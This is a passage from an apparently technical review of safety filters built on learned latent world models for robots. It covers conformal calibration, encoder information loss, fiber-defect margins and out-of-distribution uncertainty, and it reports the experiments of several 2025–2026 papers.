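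Lu and colleagues used ten agents in an environment with 20 states and 5 actions, and measured errors only for transitions with probabilities between 0.05 and 0.95. With N = 100, 7.3% of transitions passed at δ = 0.01 and 29.2% at δ = 0.1. At δ = 0.01, their bound exceeded the average error by 0.35 percentage points, compared with 5.31 for the older bound. This comparison overstates the improvement because the reported figures fit only if 100 is the number of attempts in one formula and the goal depth in the other. With 100 attempts in both, the older bound would exceed the error by about 3.6 points.

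A test in a 625-position maze gives some evidence that the method is useful. When the researchers placed a key and a door at transitions that had passed, the agent found them by a nearly optimal route, but it often got stuck in loops when they placed a pen and paper at transitions that had failed.

### Crashes that cannot be undone

The assumption that every state is reachable from every other matters most for safety, because it fails when damage is permanent. A wrecked vehicle that never drives again, for example, cannot return to its earlier states. The assumption therefore excludes some realistic control problems, although Nayebi describes it as excluding environments with permanently isolated regions rather than realistic problems.

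If a crash is permanent, the agent can complete all N attempts only if it doesn't crash before the last one. Completing them without a crash has probability (1 − p)ᴺ, while crashing on the last attempt has probability (1 − p)ᴺ⁻¹p. A perfect agent therefore prefers the option without a crash whenever p is below 1/2. The either-or test of Richens and colleagues would then give the same estimate, 0, whether the crash probability is 0.001 or 0.4, regardless of the number of attempts.

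A simulator that resets the vehicle after each crash would avoid this problem. So would the comparison with coin flips, because it needs only one crash.

Real roads also don't have a finite list of states that a vehicle can return to exactly. An observer would have to group similar situations, and the recovered probability would be an average over each group. If a short icy stretch were grouped with an otherwise safe road, the average could hide the danger.

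Richens and colleagues also show that the procedure works under a different competence assumption. If an agent acts almost optimally according to its own internal model, the procedure recovers that model, even if the model is wrong about the world. An auditor could then compare the recovered crash probability with accident records. But for a hazard with probability 0.001, the procedure would still need very deep goals to tell whether an agent's model includes the hazard.

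## Safety filters built on learned latent models, 2025 to 2026

Richens and colleagues suggested extracting a model from a capable agent and using it to check plans. Roboticists instead train a latent model directly on recordings, compute a safety value inside it, and use that value to check each action before the robot carries it out. Most of these models learn to predict observations or latent vectors, not value. Experiments with them therefore test whether a model trained on a much richer target than value can also support safety predictions it was not trained to make, which is a wider version of the question about unfitted properties.

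### How a latent safety filter works

A safety filter lets a proposed action through if the robot could still avoid failure afterwards, and otherwise substitutes a backup action. The proposals can come from any policy, or from a person with a remote control. Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy (2025), in *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis*, built such a filter on a latent model in four steps:

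1. Train the model on recorded observations and actions, including some that end in failure.
2. Train a classifier ℓ(z) that gives a positive number for the latent vector of a safe observation and a negative number for a failure.
3. Compute a safety value V by reinforcement learning on trajectories that the model generates.
4. At run time, predict the latent vector that the proposed action leads to. Carry out the action if V is above a threshold there, and otherwise take the action with the highest safety value.

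For a deterministic model, the safety value satisfies

V(z) = min{ ℓ(z), maxₐ V(f(z, a)) }.

V, unlike a reach probability, is the lowest value that ℓ reaches along a trajectory if the robot takes the safest actions from the current state on. Suppose ℓ is the distance to a wall in metres and turns negative once the vehicle is past it. A vehicle 2 metres from the wall that needs 3 metres to stop has ℓ = 2 but V = −1, so the filter has to step in well before the classifier detects a failure.

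If the model is stochastic, the equation averages V over the possible next latent vectors, which can hide a risk. An action with a 10% chance of a crash (V = −1) and a 90% chance of a safe outcome (V = 1) scores 0.8, well above the thresholds of 0.3 and 0.4 in the paper's experiments. Nakamura and colleagues mention replacing the average with a risk measure such as CVaR, or with the worst of several samples, as a possible remedy.

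The first test of the filter used a simulated car that had to steer around an obstacle, a problem whose correct answer could be calculated. The model learned from images and compass headings recorded in 2,000 random drives. Its backup policy kept the car safe for 240 of 250 starting points, compared with 246 for a filter that received the true state.

The real-world test used a robot arm and an open bag of Skittles. A policy that had learned a bad grip spilled sweets in 11 of 15 lifts without the filter and in 4 of 15 with it, and three of those four spills involved only one sweet each. The researchers trained the latent model only to predict image features and the arm's position, and trained the spill classifier afterwards. The model therefore supported a useful prediction that it had not been trained to make. Nakamura and colleagues acknowledge that the filter has no formal guarantee, because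 the model, the classifier and the safety value can all be wrong.

### When the observation lacks the information

*How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?* (Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) studies tasks in which a colour camera misses something important. In one, a robot arm held a pan of wax over a hot plate and had to lift it before the wax passed 72 °C. The researchers trained one latent model on colour images and another on colour and infrared images, then built a safety filter on each. The filter with infrared lifted the pan in all 20 trials. The filter with only colour images failed to prevent overheating in 17 of 20.

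The safety labels had influenced both models, because training the classifier also adjusted the model's encoder. But training on labels can't recover a temperature that the images don't show. Kim and colleagues estimated that colour images remove 22% of the uncertainty about whether the label is overheated or not, infrared images 80%, and both together 85%. Colour images looked much better by ordinary accuracy, at 87%, but scored 63% when safe and unsafe cases counted equally.

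These figures come from a simple classifier applied to the encoded images, so a low figure could also mean that the encoder discarded useful information. In the wax task, the missing sensor is the more likely explanation because of how the experiment was designed.

In a simulated version, a vehicle started on a hot plate, and the colour image did not show that it had burned until it left the plate. The filter trained on colour images learned to stop the vehicle on the plate, which avoided images of a burned vehicle, but the vehicle still overheated.

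Infrared images helped even when they were used only in training. Kim and colleagues trained a third model to reconstruct both kinds of image from colour input alone, and its filter lifted the pan in all 20 trials. The model's encoder gave no more information about the current temperature than before (15% by the same estimate), so the filter still couldn't time the lift accurately. It lifted the pan earlier than the filter with infrared input did, and at much more variable temperatures. The model seems to have learned that lifting the pan prevents overheating, but not how to estimate the wax's temperature.

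### Conformal calibration and its cost

The other task involved an opaque bottle that was either empty or full of rice. Colour images removed 96% of the uncertainty about whether rice had already spilled, but predicting a spill is harder because the images don't show whether the bottle is full. In the earlier notation for reach probabilities, the model could represent the crash indicator u₀ but not u₁, the probability of a crash within one step.

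Kim and colleagues ran 50 trials with a full bottle and a policy trained to spill it. For more than half of the action sequences that caused a spill, the colour-only model predicted a spill probability below 0.2. A model that also received touch-sensor data from the gripper made this mistake once.

To compensate, they used conformal calibration, which sets a filter's threshold from held-out examples. They recorded the model's predicted spill probability before each of the 50 spills and took the sixth lowest as the threshold. The filter accepts an action only if its predicted spill probability is below that number. If a new spill comes from the same conditions as the 50 old ones, its predicted probability is equally likely to take any of the 51 places in the combined ranking, so it has at most a 6/51 chance, or about 12%, of falling below the threshold.

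The argument works for any model, because a poor model gets a stricter threshold. The threshold was 0.24 for the model with touch and 0.02 for the colour-only model. Each filter let through 14% of the pours from a full bottle, close to the target. Pouring from an empty bottle is harmless, and the filter with touch allowed 60% of those pours, while the colour-only filter allowed 18%. The colour-only filter treated full and empty bottles almost alike, so it could meet the target only by refusing most pours from both.

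### When the encoder drops the information

A better sensor solves the problem only if the encoder keeps what the sensor records. *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (Mootz, Amani and Akhavian, 2026) studies a case in which the image contains the hazard but the encoder may leave it out of the latent vector.

A latent filter's decision depends only on the latent vector z and the proposed action, so it must make the same decision for any two states that share a latent vector. When an action is safe in one state and unsafe in the other, every such filter is wrong about one of them, and a better classifier can't help. Two states that produce the same observation always share a latent vector, whatever the encoder. A second encoder can therefore recover information the first one dropped only if the observation contains it.

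With a neural encoder, two recorded images almost never have exactly the same latent vector. Mootz and colleagues therefore group similar latent vectors and similar actions into cells. They define the overlap as the share of safe transitions whose cell also contains a hazard, meaning a transition that leads to failure. If cell j contains aⱼ safe transitions and bⱼ hazards, then

overlap = (sum of aⱼ over the cells with bⱼ ≥ 1) / (sum of aⱼ over all cells).

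A filter that makes one decision per cell and accepts no recorded hazard must refuse every cell that contains one, along with all the safe transitions in that cell. The overlap, which is the share of safe transitions that fall in such cells, is therefore the smallest share the filter can refuse. The filter achieves this minimum by refusing only those cells.

Suppose 100 safe transitions fall into three cells. The first cell contains 60 of them and no hazards, the second contains 30 and one hazard, and the third contains 10 and 20 hazards. The overlap is 40%, because 40 of the safe transitions share a cell with a hazard. If the filter could accept the single hazard in the second cell, it would need to refuse only 10% of the safe transitions, so one isolated hazard can raise the overlap considerably. The overlap also depends on the size of the cells, and would be 100% with one huge cell and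 0 with a separate cell for every transition. It is useful for comparing latent models at the same resolution, but it doesn't predict how often a trained filter will refuse.

### The maze with a block

The experiment used a simulated ball in a U-shaped maze, with a block at a random position. The encoders received two camera images and the ball's position and velocity, and only the images showed the block. Each action consisted of five pushes, and it counted as a hazard if the ball touched a wall or the block during the pushes or while braking afterwards. The data came from 3,000 episodes of random actions, and 16.8% of the transitions were hazards.

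Mootz and colleagues compared three ways of using the safety labels:

- The planner's latent comes from a model trained to predict the next latent vector and to infer which actions led there. The labels train only a classifier added afterwards.
- The jointly trained latent comes from the same kind of model, with prediction of the safety label added to its loss.
- The safety latent comes from a separate, smaller encoder trained only on safety labels and braking time. The planner continues to use the original model.

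They trained the same small classifier on each latent and used conformal calibration to limit accepted hazards to 2%. They also built 600 scene pairs. The two scenes in a pair have the same ball, goal and action, but the block's position makes the action a hazard in one scene and safe in the other. A filter separates a pair if it rejects the hazard and accepts the safe action.

| Result | Planner's latent | Jointly trained latent | Safety latent |
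|---|---|---|---|
| Overlap | 96–97% | 94–96% | 44–46% |
| Scene pairs separated | 0% | 10% | 86% |
| Safe actions refused | 30.2% | 31.8% | 16.1% |
| All hazards accepted | 1.8% | 2.1% | 2.1% |
| Block hazards accepted | 15.3% | 11.6% | 2.9% |
| Goals reached by the planner | 39% | 32% | 72% |

The planner's latent vector held almost no information about the block, and nothing in the original training had required the encoder to keep it. Moving the block changed the vector by about a hundred-thousandth of the typical distance between different scenes. The filter therefore made the same decision for both scenes in every pair, refusing both in 484 pairs and accepting both in 116.

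Without any filter, the planner also reached 72% of its goals, but 37% of all episodes ended in a collision with a wall and 11% in a collision with the block. The filter on the safety latent cut these rates to 6% and 1% without reducing the share of goals reached. The other two filters prevented more wall collisions, but often by stopping the ball until its time ran out. The filter on the planner's latent did this in 61% of the episodes with a reachable goal, and the filter on the jointly trained latent did so in 68%.

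The most important result for safety is that the filter on the planner's latent met its 2% target for accepted hazards overall but accepted 15.3% of those caused by the block. This is possible because most hazards involved only the walls. If one hazard in ten came from the block, for example, accepting 15.3% of those and 0.3% of the others would give 1.8% overall. An operator who saw only the overall figure would not know that the filter missed block hazards much more often than others.

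A developer could calibrate on block hazards separately, but would have to name the hazard in advance and collect at least 49 independent examples for a 2% target. A filter that can't detect the block would then also have to reject many more safe actions.

The 2% target also applies to a single hazard, not a whole journey. If a filter accepts each hazard independently with probability 0.02 and the planner proposes 35 of them, the filter has a 51% chance of accepting at least one. The calibration used random actions, and Mootz and colleagues leave extending the bound to a planner's chosen actions for future work. Planned actions may include hazards that random ones rarely produce.

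It is unclear why adding the labels to the main model's loss helped so little. The label loss had a weight of one, and the paper reports no results with other weights. The safety encoder also had a different architecture and a much smaller latent vector (20 numbers instead of 192), so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of where the labels entered the training. The results come from one environment and one latent model, with one training run for each of the first two designs.

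The refusal rates also depend on the classifier. The same classifier refused 16.1% of safe actions when it received the safety latent and 25.9% when it received the full true state, which includes the block's position. The full state contains all the relevant information, but the safety encoder puts it in a form that a small network can use more easily.

### Carrying a guarantee over to the real system

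Conformal calibration bounds an average error rate. Control engineers often want a stronger guarantee, that the system never becomes unsafe, and they can sometimes prove this for a latent model. The proof must also hold for the real system, whose latent vector doesn't move exactly as the model predicts.

Lutkus, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Latent Representations for Control Design with Provable Stability and Safety Guarantees*, calculated the margin that this requires. They use a barrier function φ, which is at least 0 in the region where the system should stay. In the latent model, the controller ensures that

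dφ/dt ≥ −αφ.

As φ approaches 0, the speed at which it may fall shrinks to 0, so the model never leaves the region. Now suppose the real latent vector's velocity differs from the predicted one by at most γ, and φ changes by at most L per unit of distance. In reality φ can then fall faster by up to Lγ, and the proof guarantees only that

φ ≥ −Lγ/α.

The developer must therefore draw the region at least Lγ/α inside the true safety limit. In one example, two vehicles must stay at least 4.5 units apart while an unmodelled disturbance pushes them together at a speed of up to 1. With L = 1 and α = 2, the margin is 0.5, so the controller enforces a distance of 5. In a simulation with the worst possible disturbance, the vehicles stayed at least 4.5 units apart.

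The encoder in this example keeps the vehicles' relative position, so all states that share a latent vector are equally safe. A learned encoder may not have this property. Lutkus and colleagues handle this by certifying a latent vector only if no unsafe state maps to it, but they do not measure how much safety can vary among states that map to the same vector.

Mootz, Nili Ahmadabadi and Akhavian (2026), in *Latent Safety Filters*, added a margin for this variation. Their paper appeared in October 2026, a month before the maze experiment. The set of states that share a latent vector is called a fiber. Let h(x) be the true safety of state x, with negative values for unsafe states, and choose one reference state in each fiber. The fiber defect D(z) is the largest amount by which h falls below the reference state's value among the reachable states in the fiber. If φ never exceeds the safety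 of the reference state, then

h(x) ≥ φ(z) − D(z) ≥ −(Lγ/α + D_max),

where D_max is the largest defect of any reachable fiber. To keep h above 0, the developer has to subtract both margins from φ and check that the controller can still enforce the stricter limit.

The two margins are independent, and the model's error can be 0 while the defect is infinite. In one example, the state consists of x₁ and x₂, but the encoder keeps only x₁, which stays at 0.5. True safety is measured by h = 1 − x₁ − 0.5x₂, while the barrier function φ = 1 − x₁ always equals 0.5. The hidden variable x₂ starts at no more than 0.8 and follows dx₂/dt = x₁ − ax₂.

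- If a = 0.8, x₂ never exceeds 0.8, so h never falls below 0.1.
- If a = 0.4, x₂ approaches 1.25 and h approaches −0.125, which is unsafe.
- If a is 0 or negative, x₂ can grow without limit, and no certificate based on the latent vector can exist.

The latent model is exact in all three cases, because x₁ really is constant. Monitoring its prediction error would therefore reveal nothing.

The same thing happens with a cart that balances a pole on a track. An encoder that keeps only the pole's angle and angular velocity keeps everything needed to predict the pole's motion, which doesn't depend on the cart's position. Mootz and colleagues simulated two runs with the same initial pole angle. The cart started at rest in the centre in the first run, and 1.5 metres from the centre and moving outwards in the second. The latent vectors were identical throughout, yet the carts left the track at opposite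 ends, after 9.0 and 1.8 seconds.

An encoder can discard a variable that has no effect on safety, just as proper value equivalence lets a model predict anything about a variable that no relevant value depends on. It can also discard a variable that does affect safety if differences in that variable die away over time, because the defect then stays finite. For linear systems, the October paper proves under some technical conditions that a finite margin exists exactly when safety does not depend on any discarded component that grows.

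In a further experiment, the researchers trained 60 small encoders for the cart and pole. Half learned only to predict the latent vector's motion and to imitate an expert controller. The other half also had to make the cart's position readable from the latent vector. Both groups imitated the expert equally well, and all but one of the 60 kept the cart on the track.

On a scale where safety is 1 at the centre of the track and 0 at the edge, the median estimated fiber defect was 0.80 without the position loss and 0.03 with it. After subtracting both margins, none of the 29 usable encoders trained without the position loss left any region to certify, compared with 29 of 30 trained with it. The dynamics error did not reflect this difference, and was slightly higher on average with the position loss (1.29 against 0.96).

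A developer who compared these encoders by control performance or prediction error would therefore have had no reason to prefer the ones that could support a safety guarantee. However, the encoders received the true state instead of images, and the margins are estimates from samples, not proven bounds. The number that passed also depends on α, and with α = 1 instead of 4, only 3 of the 30 encoders in the second group passed.

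The fiber defect is hard to use because it requires the true state and a numerical measure of safety. When the data contain only safe and unsafe labels, the defect equals 1 if even one fiber contains both. The overlap is meant for such data.

### Unfamiliar situations

The margin for dynamics error, Lγ/α, assumes a known limit γ on the model's error, but nobody knows how wrong a learned model is outside its training data. The filter trained on Skittles still worked with bags of other colours, but it failed to prevent spills from two kinds of M&M's bags, which are stiffer. In the simulated car test, a model trained without right turns made the filter too cautious, so it treated states as hopeless if only a right turn could save the car.

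Optimistic errors are more dangerous. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) gives an example in which the training data never showed a car entering a forbidden area. When the model had to predict the outcome of such a move, it predicted that the car would jump to a safe place elsewhere. A safety value computed from this prediction would indicate that the move was safe.

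Their filter therefore treats unfamiliar transitions as failures. They train several small networks to predict the next latent vector and measure how much the networks disagree. The disagreement, u, is meant to reflect a lack of training data and not the randomness of the environment. The classifier's output is then replaced by

min{ ℓ(z), κ(ε − u) },

where κ is a positive constant. This is negative if the classifier detects a failure or if the disagreement exceeds the threshold ε. Since the safety value looks ahead, the filter also avoids actions that would lead to unfamiliar situations later.

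Conformal calibration sets ε using held-out ordinary trajectories, so it limits how often the filter mistakes familiar transitions for unfamiliar ones. It does not limit how many unfamiliar hazards the filter misses, because the developers have no examples of them. In the rice and maze experiments, calibration instead limited the share of hazards that the filter accepted.

In a simulated task, a robot had to pull the middle block out of a stack of three without toppling the top one. Over 1,000 starting positions, the policy failed 41% of the time without a filter, 30% with the earlier latent filter, and 20% with the uncertainty-aware one. The share of unfinished attempts rose from 1% to 8%. A variant that did not separate lack of data from randomness failed slightly less often (18%) but left 28% of attempts unfinished. When the researchers replayed 50 action sequences that had brought down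 a real Jenga tower, the uncertainty-aware filter prevented more collapses than the earlier one.

Seo and colleagues point out that a model can still mispredict a familiar transition. Disagreement between networks also can't reveal what the encoder has dropped, because the networks receive only the latent vector and the action. In the maze, their input would have been almost the same wherever the block was.

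### Constraints chosen at run time

These filters protect only against hazards that the developers chose before training the safety value. Nakamura and colleagues note that each new constraint requires computing a new safety value. *AnySafe* (Agrawal, Seo and colleagues, 2025) instead lets the user specify the constraint at run time with an image. For example, a robot that clears a table might have to keep objects out of one area today and a different area tomorrow.

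The system encodes the user's image as a latent vector z_c and treats a state as a failure if its latent vector is too similar to z_c. The safety value V(z; z_c) takes both vectors as inputs. During training, random images from the recordings serve as constraints, so the network learns to avoid many situations. Agrawal and colleagues report that this filter performs about as well on a given constraint as one trained for that constraint alone.

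A safety team would want to be able to ask a reusable model about a new hazard after training, and this method comes closest to allowing that. But the original latent vectors often did not measure similarity well enough, so the researchers had to train another network, with supervision, to extract the features relevant to failure. They then used labelled pairs of similar situations to set the similarity threshold by conformal calibration. The resulting guarantee covers the recognition of similar situations but not the safety value, which may have its own errors.

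The extra network can emphasise information in the latent vector, but it can't restore what the encoder discarded. If such a filter ran on the planner's latent vector from the maze, and a user gave it an image of the ball touching the block, the vector would record the ball's position but not the block's. The filter would therefore keep the ball away from that position even when the block was elsewhere, and would let the ball hit the block anywhere else.
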